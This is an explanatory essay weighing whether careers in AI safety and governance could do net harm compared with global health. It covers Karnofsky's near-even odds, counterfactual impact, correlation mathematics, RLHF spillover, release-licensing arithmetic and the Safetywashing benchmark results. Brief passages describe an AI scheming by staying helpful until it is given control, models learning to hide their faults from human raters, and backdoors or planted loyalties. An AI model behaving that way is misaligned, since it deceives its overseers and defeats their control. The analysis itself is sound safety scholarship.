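# Could a career in AI risk do net harm? Sign uncertainty and the comparison with global health

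## The objection and the terms it uses

Career advisers for people who want to do good often recommend working on the risks of artificial intelligence, in either AI safety or AI governance. AI safety is mostly technical research on how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and how to catch and contain the ones that don't. AI governance is work on the rules under which companies and governments build and use these systems, from a firm's internal policies to national laws and treaties. A common objection is that this work may do more harm than good, while work in a field such as global health reliably helps.

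Some of the best support for the objection comes from people who give the advice. In July 2025 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, interviewed Holden Karnofsky for *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined AI project could be reasonably confident of a net benefit, say 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do nothing or do harm, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky replied that he tends to think it is "worse than 51/49".

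His own figure was "50+ε%", where ε is a quantity just above zero, so he did not mean that harm is the likelier outcome. He thinks people will always be prone to overestimate how robustly good their actions are, and that each newly noticed consideration tends to push an honest estimate closer to even. One reason is that he worries both about AI systems taking over the world and about the wrong humans taking it over, and a measure against the first can make the second more likely. He said he has to live with the possibility that his own ultimate impact will be negative. Yet in the same answer he called AI safety a great cause to work in, and he closed the interview by saying it was "insane" for listeners not even to have looked for a job in the field.

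Wiblin and Karnofsky disagreed less than it appears from their numbers, because the odds depend on how far ahead one looks. Wiblin thought 51/49 realistic for effects over a billion years. For effects judged 20, 30 or 50 years from now, he thought 60/40 fair for work on security, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend) and interpretability (the study of how models work internally). Karnofsky more or less agreed that a narrower scope makes 60/40 more reasonable. But he said most people who enter the field are not doing it for narrow effects, and he sees almost even odds over the very long run.

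The meaning of the ratio also changed during the conversation. In his first question, Wiblin grouped neutral results with harmful ones. Later he said that nearly all of this work probably makes no difference, and he applied the 60/40 ratio only to work that does. A project with a 90% chance of changing nothing, a 6% chance of helping and a 4% chance of doing harm would be 60/40 on the later reading and 6/94 on the earlier one. The later reading matters more here because the objection is about harm, not wasted effort. Neither man offered data for his figures, which are informed guesses.

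Karnofsky has worked on both global health and AI risk. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder whose programmes have included farm animal welfare as well as AI risk. About six months before the interview he joined Anthropic, where he advises on preparing for risks from advanced AI. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a *frontier AI company*, meaning one that builds the most capable AI models.

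He also has a great deal of money at stake there. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and one of its seven co-founders. In 2025 Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars, which is now far too low. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amodei held 241.4 million shares before the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, including options and stock units held by her husband. At the offer price of $83, reported in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the holding comes to about $20 billion, minus the cost of exercising the options. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, Transformer reports. Karnofsky told Wiblin that the worry about bias was legitimate,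 and that people should weigh his arguments instead of trusting him.

His financial stake gives more reason to doubt his recommendation than to doubt his odds. Someone with a fortune in an AI company has a motive to speak well of AI jobs, especially jobs at AI companies, but much less motive to say that such jobs are nearly as likely to hurt as to help. Still, that admission partly serves his interest, because if nobody can be confident about the effect of AI work, Anthropic's critics can't be confident that the company does harm.

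### Why career advisers put AI first

The advice comes mainly from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. 80,000 Hours applies this idea to careers. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* rates a problem highly if it is large, few people are working on it, and extra work can make headway. The organisation came to focus on AI in stages, and the causes it focused on earlier are now the usual alternatives to an AI career.

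Global health, the "safe" side of the comparison, could itself do a great deal of good. People in extreme poverty are about 20 times poorer than those on the United States poverty line, so a given sum should go roughly 20 times as far in helping them. Picking the best health programmes instead of average ones might multiply the benefit by another five, making it 100 times that of ordinary charity in a rich country. 80,000 Hours checks this estimate by comparing the cost of saving a life. Britain's National Health Service and many American agencies will spend over $1 million to save one, while GiveWell has found charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000. On these figures, a year's work at an organisation such as the Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country.

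Factory farming came next. By the organisation's count, about a trillion animals, including fish, die in it each year, while philanthropists spend only about $400 million a year trying to end it. One set of campaigns, which cost around $85 million over ten years, persuaded hundreds of companies in the United States and the European Union to switch to cage-free eggs. The switch added one to three cents to the cost of an egg and has kept about a billion chickens out of cages.

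Concern for future generations moved AI to the top of 80,000 Hours' priorities. If humanity lasts another 100 million years, at one generation per century, a million generations are still to come. 80,000 Hours compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if we count only people alive today, but enormously worse if we also count everyone who would have lived later. This is the case for working on existential risks, which are risks of extinction or of some other permanent loss of civilisation's potential. The organisation now places advanced AI among the gravest of these risks, particularly because humans could lose control of autonomous systems and because dictators or other groups could use AI to concentrate power in their own hands. It also thinks the field is small for its importance, with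 probably around 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many of the other risks from AI.

Karnofsky is unusually upbeat about making progress on AI risk. A few years ago, he says, almost nothing anyone did about AI had a direct effect. In the interview he lists 39 projects he would like to see done. They include deliberately training deceptive models to learn how to detect deception, building filters that stop users from tricking a model into dangerous answers, and securing the training process so that nobody can plant a hidden loyalty in a model. Companies and nonprofits need lawyers, security staff and managers for this work, as well as researchers. Much of the work now has measurable results, so people can tell whether they have solved the problem they are working on.

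A measurable result does not show that the solution has left the world better off. For example, a filter may block every attack in a test, and the company may then feel safe enough to release a more dangerous model. Across the ranking, from malaria to chickens to AI, the stakes grow and the evidence about whether a particular effort helps gets weaker. There are randomised trials for health treatments, and pledges and hen counts for cage-free campaigns. Nobody can run a trial on the long-run future, so the case for any one project there rests on argument.

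### The argument and its parts

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Work on AI risk has a substantial chance of doing net harm.
2. Causes such as global health reliably do good.
3. This difference in reliability should count heavily when someone chooses a career.
4. Therefore many people should prefer the reliable cause.

Karnofsky accepts much of this. His odds amount to a strong version of premise 1. He comes close to premise 2 when he says that people who want a "small-scope, robustly positive impact" should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty, though he adds that even bed nets have nearly even odds, counting all their effects on future generations. He also partly accepts premise 3, since he thinks doubt about the direction of AI work partly offsets the size of the stakes. But he doesn't draw the conclusion, because he thinks AI still comes out somewhat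 ahead. A person can therefore believe the first two premises and still take the AI job, and much of the dispute is over the word "heavily".

Premise 1 is a claim about the *sign* of an action's overall effect, which is whether the effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of its size. For example, a drug that cures one patient and kills a hundred has a negative sign. *Sign uncertainty* is not knowing whether an action does more good than harm overall.

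An effort *backfires* when it worsens the problem it was meant to reduce, as when a reassuring safety test leads a company to release a dangerous model. A project can also have a negative sign without backfiring. Wiblin mentions alignment research that succeeds in making AI systems obedient, and so gives a group planning to seize power a more dependable tool. The research would have achieved what the researchers wanted but still left the world worse off.

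Critics of AI risk work worry mainly that it could speed up AI, lend credibility to the companies that build it, or provoke races between companies or countries. The first worry is about *capabilities*, meaning what AI systems can do. Capabilities work makes these systems more powerful or more useful, for example by training a model to write longer programs without mistakes.

The relevant measure of a career choice is its *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happens if a person does the work and what would have happened otherwise. If a company would have hired someone else equally good, the person who takes the job adds almost nothing, however valuable the work is. Likewise, they add almost no harm if a replacement would have done the same harm.

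The next section, "What makes a career's effect positive or negative", applies these ideas to premise 1. It also covers a limit on Karnofsky's odds, which describe one person's choice of project and not the field as a whole. He thinks the field's combined efforts are more likely to help. The evidence on the three ways of backfiring follows in "How safety research can speed up or license dangerous AI", "Safety-motivated people who advanced frontier AI", "How safety staff can lend companies credibility" and "How governance and advocacy can make AI riskier". "How reliably global health work does good" covers premise 2.

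Premise 3 is about how to choose, and the usual starting point is *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 49% chance of causing 1,000 deaths. Its expected value is 510 minus 490, or 20 lives saved, which is better than saving ten people for certain but worse than saving thirty. Near-even odds therefore do not settle the choice by themselves. They reduce the gamble's value to a small fraction of the stakes, but if the stakes are large enough, that fraction can still exceed the value of the safe option. The section "How much sign risk lowers expected value" works through the arithmetic.

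Someone may also reject expected value as the measure. Three sections discuss reasons to do so: "Risk aversion about the difference one makes", "Whether causing harm counts for more than failing to help" and "Choosing when no probability can be given". If one of these reasons holds, the objection could succeed even if the AI job has higher expected value.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a person who takes premise 1 seriously has to leave AI to escape the danger. But a lawyer at a frontier company, a researcher at a nonprofit and a campaigner for new laws run different risks of making things worse. "Choosing AI roles that are unlikely to backfire" discusses how much of the danger a careful choice of job can remove.

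## What makes a career's effect positive or negative

AI safety work can do damage and still make the world safer overall. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. It made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) counts that speed-up as a downside, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. It adds that people disagree strongly about which research does so.

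Suppose a project lowers the chance of a catastrophe by three in a million because it makes models easier to control, and raises it by one in a million because it speeds up AI development and leaves less time to prepare. The speed-up is a harmful side effect, but the project still lowers the risk by two in a million overall. If the two numbers were swapped, the project would backfire. Listing the ways AI work does damage therefore can't establish premise 1 unless the damage is also weighed against the benefits.

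Whether a career's effect is positive or negative depends on four choices: what to compare the work with, how far ahead to look, what counts as a good outcome, and whether to judge by the evidence at the time or by what happened in the end. People who make these choices differently can disagree about whether a job does net harm even if they agree on every fact about it.

### Who would have done the job otherwise

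*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) describes a hypothetical graduate, Sophie, who works as a charity doctor in a poor country and saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, a slightly less efficient doctor would have taken it and saved nine, so her counterfactual effect is one life a week.

Whether a career's effect is positive or negative can also depend on who would otherwise do the job. In another of MacAskill's examples, Sophie considers an engineering job at a petrochemical company whose emissions harm people by warming the climate. Someone else will take the job if she doesn't, so she makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement. If it emits less, her choice has a positive effect even though the company does harm.

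Someone in a job that does good can also have a negative effect if they do it worse than the person who would otherwise have had it, as 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* points out. If Sophie saves eight lives a week and the other doctor would have saved nine, one more person dies each week because she has the job. Premise 2 of the objection, that global health reliably does good, is a claim about a cause, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular person does good by taking a job there.

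80,000 Hours thinks it is a weak defence of a risky AI job to say that the company would fill the post anyway, an argument known as replaceability. Employers usually offer a job to the person they expect to do it best, and if the work is harmful, a better worker does more harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit increases the total amount of work done. The person who would have had the job goes to work somewhere else, with effects that are very hard to trace. And a worker whose true effect is only half of what it seems can still do great harm. In its early days 80,000 Hours used replaceability as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, but it later called its own picture misleadingly simple.

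A safety-minded applicant may differ in both caution and skill from the person who would otherwise be hired. How much each difference matters depends on the job. There is plenty of room for caution in deciding whether a model is safe to release, but very little in making training runs more efficient, where most of the applicant's extra skill would speed up AI development.

The baseline also depends on how many people are choosing. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky imagined that everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies. He expects that AI progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome a slower pace, all else equal, but thinks this would be bad on net because the people still building AI would care less about the risks. If he is right, one person's refusal would barely slow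 AI. But this is a guess, and Karnofsky works at Anthropic, which gives him a reason to favor it.

### How far ahead to look

Wiblin's odds for the same work moved from 60/40 to 51/49 when he looked further ahead. Suppose an action is certain to do one unit of good over the next 20 years, but its later effects are unpredictable and equally likely to add or subtract a hundred units. Over the whole future, the action is as likely to do net harm as net good, because the later effects are much larger than the early one. Its average effect is still one unit of good because of the early benefit.

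If an action's effects fade with time, its overall effect has the same sign as its short-run effect. Karnofsky doesn't expect effects to fade, for AI or for anything else, which is why he gave bed nets, too, nearly even odds of doing net good or net harm.

The objection is therefore fair only if it uses the same time horizon for both careers. People can easily judge AI work by its effect on the next million generations but a bed net by whether a child survives the year. Over the short horizon, health work looks robustly good and AI work looks like a 60/40 bet, so health work looks much more reliable. Over the longest horizon, if Karnofsky is right, both are close to even bets, and most of that difference disappears. The objection works only with the short horizon and a reason to set aside later effects. One possible reason is *cluelessness*, which means having no adequate basis for comparing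 an action's total consequences with those of the alternative.

A short horizon lowers the stakes of AI work because it leaves out future generations. The stakes are still not small, because an AI catastrophe in the 2030s would affect people who are already alive.

### When AI safety succeeds and the result is still bad

Most AI safety work aims to keep humanity alive and in control of AI. Whether that outcome is good depends on one's moral views, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

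**A small group might seize power.** People who want to take over a country by force have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI systems that do whatever their owners tell them would remove that check. Karnofsky adds that a human takeover might be worse than an AI one, because a human might be more likely to inflict suffering on purpose.

The best reply is that some safety work makes both kinds of takeover harder. Karnofsky's example is protecting a model's integrity, which means making sure that nobody has planted a secret loyalty in it or a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how it behaves. This protects against both human plotters and AI systems that do research and could plant loyalties in their successors. It also helps even if some companies don't do it. If attackers have sabotaged seven companies out of ten, the world still has three sources of AI it can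 trust. Protection against theft is less useful when only some companies have it, because a thief can steal a similar model from a company that doesn't. The danger of a power grab is therefore a strong objection to research that only makes AI more obedient, but a much weaker objection to work on integrity.

**AI systems might have interests of their own.** Karnofsky wonders whether AI systems could turn out to be better than people, by which time humans may have learned to keep them "completely under our thumb". If AI systems can suffer, controlling them could harm a vast number of minds. Control could also be a mistake if they would run the world more wisely than people. 80,000 Hours also lists the moral status of digital minds among its emerging priorities.

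Companies can control AI systems and still treat them decently. For example, they can let a model leave a conversation and try to find out what it prefers, which are both among the projects in Karnofsky's interview. Alignment may also be kinder than control alone, because a system that shares its makers' aims has less to be frustrated about than a guarded system that wants something else. A critic can answer that designing a mind to enjoy serving is wrong. Nobody knows enough about whether AI systems have experiences to settle this.

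A stronger reply to the idea that AI might rule better is that an AI's good manners are poor evidence of benevolence. Karnofsky remarks that chatbots are certainly more polite than people, but in the same interview he says that an AI planning a takeover would do best to be helpful, harmless and honest until people had put it in charge of everything. We would therefore expect good manners from both a benevolent AI and a patient schemer. Humans who stay in control can also give AI systems rights later, if they are willing to, but if they lose control they may never regain it.

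**A surviving civilisation might contain vast suffering.** *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay by someone who once considered AI safety the top cause, warns that humanity could take factory farming to other planets or run computer simulations full of suffering minds. The essay considers the reply that people will come to care more about animals, or that laboratory-grown meat will become cheap, but argues that even a 10% chance of neither happening leaves the value of preventing extinction unclear.

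Whether that 10% chance of a bad future makes survival a loss on average depends on how bad that future would be. If extinction is worth 0, a good future +1 and a bad future −*x*, then survival is worth 0.9 − 0.1*x* on average, which is positive if the bad future is less than nine times as bad as the good one is good. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, can disagree about whether it would be. Negative utilitarians count only suffering, so for them the good future is worth nothing and any chance of the bad one makes survival a loss. Most people would reject that view because it also implies that it would be good if all life ended painlessly tomorrow.

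The calculation is also weak because it compares survival with an empty universe. An AI that had eliminated humanity might itself spread through space and create suffering minds for its own purposes. In that case, preventing a takeover could reduce suffering, and so be good even from a negative utilitarian's point of view.

The case for expecting a good future is that nearly everyone wants to be happy and hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Most large-scale suffering is a by-product of something else people want, such as cheap eggs, and a richer civilisation with better technology can produce the eggs without the suffering. However, it took years of campaigning to get companies to pay a few cents more for cage-free eggs, and factory farming spread as countries grew richer. The argument gives some reason to expect more good than bad, but it doesn't establish how much more. It also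 gives little reassurance about the risk of a dictator who enjoys cruelty.

### The evidence at the time and the result

Suppose a researcher takes a job because the best evidence suggests 60/40 odds that she will help. She develops a promising way to align AI, and other people adopt it and neglect a rival approach. Hers fails, but the rival would have worked. Karnofsky mentions this as one way alignment research could do "tremendous harm". Her career was a disaster in its results, even though taking the job was a good choice given the evidence she had.

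Premise 1 is about a career's results, but the objection concludes with advice about which career to choose. People have to choose before they know the results. The chance of a bad result is one of the things to weigh, and a career that might turn out badly can still be the right one to take.

Karnofsky has heard of people who do great safety work but annoy one particular person, and he half-jokingly tells himself that this might be why everyone goes extinct. Nobody could foresee a freak quarrel like that, so it is not a fair reason to lower the odds that a career in AI risk does good. Wiblin pointed out that an annoying colleague can do damage in any field. Karnofsky replied that the danger is greater in AI because people there disagree about which direction to go. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but in AI, whatever someone is trying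 to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite. That disagreement is a fair reason to lower the odds, because it is evidence available today.

Even if we judge people's choices by the evidence they had, we can still fault them for avoiding evidence. An applicant can often learn something about the baseline by asking the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them, as 80,000 Hours suggests.

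### One worker and the whole field

Wiblin found it hard to believe that nearly even odds could apply to the whole field. If twice as many people worked on every approach to AI risk, he said, the chance that this would help should surely be higher than 51%. Karnofsky agreed, saying that "when you increase your sample size, your noise goes down."

The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains it by comparing jurors to tosses of a coin slightly biased towards the truth. If each juror is right more often than not, and their judgments are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

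The same reasoning works for careers. Suppose each worker has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm. On average, 1,000 workers do 20 units of net good. The total typically varies by about 32 units either way (its standard deviation), so it is positive about 74% of the time. With 10,000 workers, the average is 200 and the typical variation is 100, so the total is positive about 98% of the time. The chance rises because the average grows in proportion to the number of workers, while the typical variation grows only with the square root of that number.

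All this assumes that the workers succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that the correlation between any two of them is only 0.01, so that if one worker does good, the chance that another does good rises from 51% to about 51.5%. Then 1,000 workers have only about a 58% chance of a positive total, and 10,000 workers have about the same chance.

The correlation matters so much because each worker's edge is so small. A correlation of 0.01 would arise if a shared influence typically moved everyone's chances up or down by about five percentage points. A one-point edge can't make up for that, and hiring more people doesn't help, because the shared influence affects them too. In this example, 1,000 correlated workers average out their mistakes only as well as 91 independent ones, and no number of correlated workers can do better than 100 independent ones.

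Correlation is less of a problem when it stays within small groups. The last column of the table shows the case where people work in teams of ten, with a strong correlation of 0.5 within each team and none between teams.

| Number of workers | Independent | Correlation of 0.01 between everyone | Correlation of 0.5 within teams of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74% | 58% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 58% | 80% |

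*Chance that the field's total effect is positive, with 51/49 odds for each worker (normal approximation).*

AI safety workers probably share influences across the whole field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can make the same mistake without talking to each other, because they rely on the same evidence, concepts or methods, and that the resulting correlations are usually positive. For example, two researchers who have never met may both trust a safety test that doesn't work. The moral standard for judging their work is an even broader shared influence. If it would be bad for humanity to stay in control, everyone who helps it do so is causing harm, and a larger field causes more.

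Karnofsky's version of the argument assumes the opposite. He imagines "some anticorrelation and some lack of correlation" between workers, so that adding people moves the odds further from even. The mathematics supports him if the field works that way. In its review of voting research, *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reports that negative correlation can make a group more accurate, because one person's error offsets another's. It also reports that a single influential source can cap a group's accuracy, whatever the group's size.

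But in a large group, the average correlation can't be very negative. If A tends to fail when B succeeds, and B tends to fail when C succeeds, then A and C tend to succeed together. Among 1,000 workers, the average correlation can't go below about −0.001, but it can be as high as 1. At a correlation of 0.01, the field has a 58% chance of helping, which is enough for Karnofsky's modest claim that a bigger field would do better than 51/49 but too low for Wiblin's stronger claim that the field's effort helps "with reasonably high confidence".

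Even these figures depend on the form of the correlation. Braha and de Aguiar cite work showing that groups with the same individual accuracy and the same correlation between pairs can have very different chances of getting the right answer. With 51/49 odds and a correlation of 0.01, a very large field could do a little good 99% of the time and fail completely the other 1%, or do slight harm 95% of the time and a great deal of good the other 5%. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the odds that it is positive are very different. The example also assumes that every worker has an equal effect. If a few founders and lab leaders account for most of the field's impact, there are far fewer independent bets than workers.

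Someone choosing a career still faces their own 51/49 odds, not the field's, however many colleagues they have. An adviser or funder who influences thousands of careers has more reason to consider the total effect, but they can also make it riskier. If they send everyone to the same few employers to work on the same idea, the mistakes will be correlated and won't average out. Karnofsky warned that even someone who sets out to double the number of people working on everything "might do it in a way that's counterproductive".

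## How safety research can speed up or license dangerous AI

Safety research can increase the danger from AI by making AI systems more useful. Companies then earn more from them and build more powerful ones sooner. This is a *capability spillover*, an advance in capabilities that comes from work meant to improve safety. Research can also license a dangerous system by making it look safe enough that its developer goes ahead with a release it would otherwise have delayed.

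### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The main example of a spillover is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newly trained language model only predicts text. If someone asks it for a soup recipe, it may continue with three more recipe requests, because some web pages are lists of such requests. RLHF helps turn the model into an assistant that answers the question.

The model first writes several answers to each of many requests, and people mark the ones they prefer. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving every answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. Finally, engineers train the original model to write answers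 that score highly. They use the reward model for this because people couldn't read all the answers this training requires.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards controlling AI systems whose work people can't easily check. But a model that does what people want is also a better product. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022. Critics say that safety researchers removed one of the main obstacles to selling language models, and that the money and competition that followed sped up AI development.

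Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) argues that RLHF research sped up AI progress only a little and benefited safety more. He says companies could have done nearly as well by training models to imitate good answers, and that someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He "wildly" guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

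Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied there that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He thought its effect was like adding $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano objected to the figure, but could accept it once he learned that Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion only 2–5% of the total. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT. Habryka still thought the extra money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it went directly into building general AI.

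They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more weight to the free, simple chat window and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. OpenAI had released a model trained to imitate highly rated answers, then one trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two.

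Habryka's best evidence came a few weeks later, when Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that was hostile to its users. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next-best method after RLHF. If so, RLHF made the difference between a product that could be sold widely and one that couldn't, but this comparison depends entirely on that guess.

Another critic argued to Christiano that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did neither harm nor good, and if they wouldn't have, it sped up AI. Christiano answered that in most of science the main effect anyone has is to make things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. He is right, but to defend his work he then has to compare how much sooner RLHF let safety researchers start on the problems that come after it with how much closer it brought powerful AI.

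Suppose 30 researchers could start on those later problems a year sooner, a gain of 30 researcher-years. If powerful AI then arrives two weeks sooner, a field of 1,000 safety researchers loses about 38 researcher-years, so the net effect is slightly bad. If it arrives only one week sooner, the loss is about 19 researcher-years and the net effect is good. Christiano's range for ChatGPT, one to four weeks, includes both cases. Only part of that speed-up would be due to RLHF, but the example shows how easily the net effect can switch between good and bad, even when everyone agrees that the speed-up was small.

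The timing of the lost weeks also matters. Christiano expects most useful safety work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, so losing a week then would do much more harm than losing a week in 2023. He also thinks that slower progress now would mostly lead to faster progress later, because companies would start from lower spending and could increase it more abruptly. 80,000 Hours describes a similar danger, a "hardware overhang", in which computing power keeps growing while AI research stalls, and AI then advances suddenly when researchers use all the available computing power. If progress works this way, the weeks lost to RLHF were mostly early ones, when less useful safety work would have been done.

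Christiano concedes that most of the benefits he claims aren't real if training on human judgments can't be developed into a way of controlling very capable AI. The speed-up would remain, with few benefits to offset it.

### Interpretability and capability evaluations

Interpretability research could spill over into making AI more capable. An engineer who finds the part of a model that produces confident mistakes can use that knowledge to catch deception or to build a more accurate product. Interpretability has had no commercial success comparable to ChatGPT, so this worry is more a prediction than a conclusion drawn from past cases.

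Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the tools and prompts they use to do this can also improve products. Some researchers deliberately build small models that deceive or seek power, to study them. One of Christiano's critics objected that the most realistic of these models would need the same abilities that make future systems dangerous.

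A test made for safety research can also become a target for AI developers. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help researchers learn how people can get truthful answers from AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. But *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests, used GPQA as half of its measure of a model's general knowledge. However, companies would probably have written hard science questions anyway, so any one test is likely to speed up progress only a little. Unlike RLHF, an evaluation can also delay a release if it finds a dangerous ability.

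### When research tips the decision to release

Suppose a developer will release a system only if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is below 10%. It puts the chance at 12%, but the true risk is 25%. Safety researchers then fix some of the faults, which lowers the developer's estimate to 6% and the true risk to 15%. The system is safer, but the developer is now willing to release it.

Whether the research helped depends on what the developer would have done without it. If competition would have pushed the developer to release the system anyway, the research cut the risk from 25% to 15%. If the developer would instead have done more safety work and released the system later at a true risk of 8%, the research brought the release forward and raised the risk from 8% to 15%.

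Let *p* be the chance that the developer would have released the system anyway. On average, the research lowers the risk by 10*p* − 7(1 − *p*) points, or 17*p* − 7. It does net harm if *p* is below 7/17, or about 41%. If *p* is 80%, the research lowers the risk by 6.6 points on average, and if *p* is 20%, it raises the risk by 3.6 points.

The same research is therefore more likely to backfire at a cautious developer than at a reckless one, because the cautious developer might otherwise have waited to release the system. A reckless developer would have released it anyway, so any reduction in risk is a gain.

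The 41% threshold depends heavily on how much safer the delay would have made the system. If the later release would have carried a 13% risk instead of 8%, early release adds only two percentage points of risk, and the research does net harm only when *p* is below 17%. If the research had cut the true risk below 8%, it would have helped in either case. The danger is that the research only partly succeeds and the developer believes it has fully succeeded.

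Better estimates of the risk would remove only some of the danger. Suppose the developer knows the true risk but tolerates up to 20%, because it would collect the profits while everyone would suffer the catastrophe. It would still hold the system back at a 25% risk and release it if safety research cut the risk to 15%.

### Wei Dai on legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) applies a similar argument to the choice of research topic. Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can understand it and are therefore unlikely to allow an AI system's release until it is solved. A chatbot that explains how to make a bomb is a legible problem. A problem is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or commonly overlooked. For example, an AI might do lasting damage by acting on mistaken moral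 views that nobody had thought to question.

Dai argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so work on legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing an existential catastrophe. He thinks the best work makes illegible problems legible, which is almost as good as solving them. An illegible problem is hard to solve directly, and even a good solution may never reach the finished system if the people in charge don't see why they need it.

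Dai's argument depends on leaders stopping for legible problems, which in the release example means that *p* is low. One reader who replied to Dai doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This is evidence against caution at one company and one customer, and other developers may behave differently. But where unsolved problems don't stop a release, fixing them doesn't make it happen sooner.

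Another reader distrusted this kind of argument, in which the reason not to improve something is that other people may react badly. Dai replied that the case against capabilities research is the same kind of argument, since even a powerful new model does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it. This is a good answer for people who already avoid capabilities work because of how others would use it, since they can't dismiss the licensing worry just because it depends on other people's decisions.

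The same reader worried less about lost time than about fixes for legible problems that make the illegible ones worse. His main example was RLHF. People reward answers that look good, so a model can learn to hide its faults rather than correct them. Christiano replies to this kind of objection that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak judges, and study the resulting failures. That helps researchers who look for hidden faults, but it doesn't stop a developer from trusting a model that behaves well in public.

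Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Dai acknowledges. Working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to get others to understand it. His argument is most convincing for problems that every company already sees and that would embarrass companies or drive away their customers. Companies have their own reasons to solve these problems, so an outside researcher adds little to safety, and whatever she does add may bring a release forward.

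### What safety scores measure

A developer that judges its own systems relies partly on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. If a score goes up when the danger hasn't gone down, the developer can use it to justify a release.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They gave 26 chat models 12 capability tests and combined the results into the single score that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the rankings, where 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order.

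| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31% |
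| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

*Selected results for chat models from Ren and colleagues.*

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

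Sometimes the reason is purely mathematical. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives its confidence as 90%, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives its confidence as 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. But the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better, because it also rewards accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure that doesn't reward accuracy.

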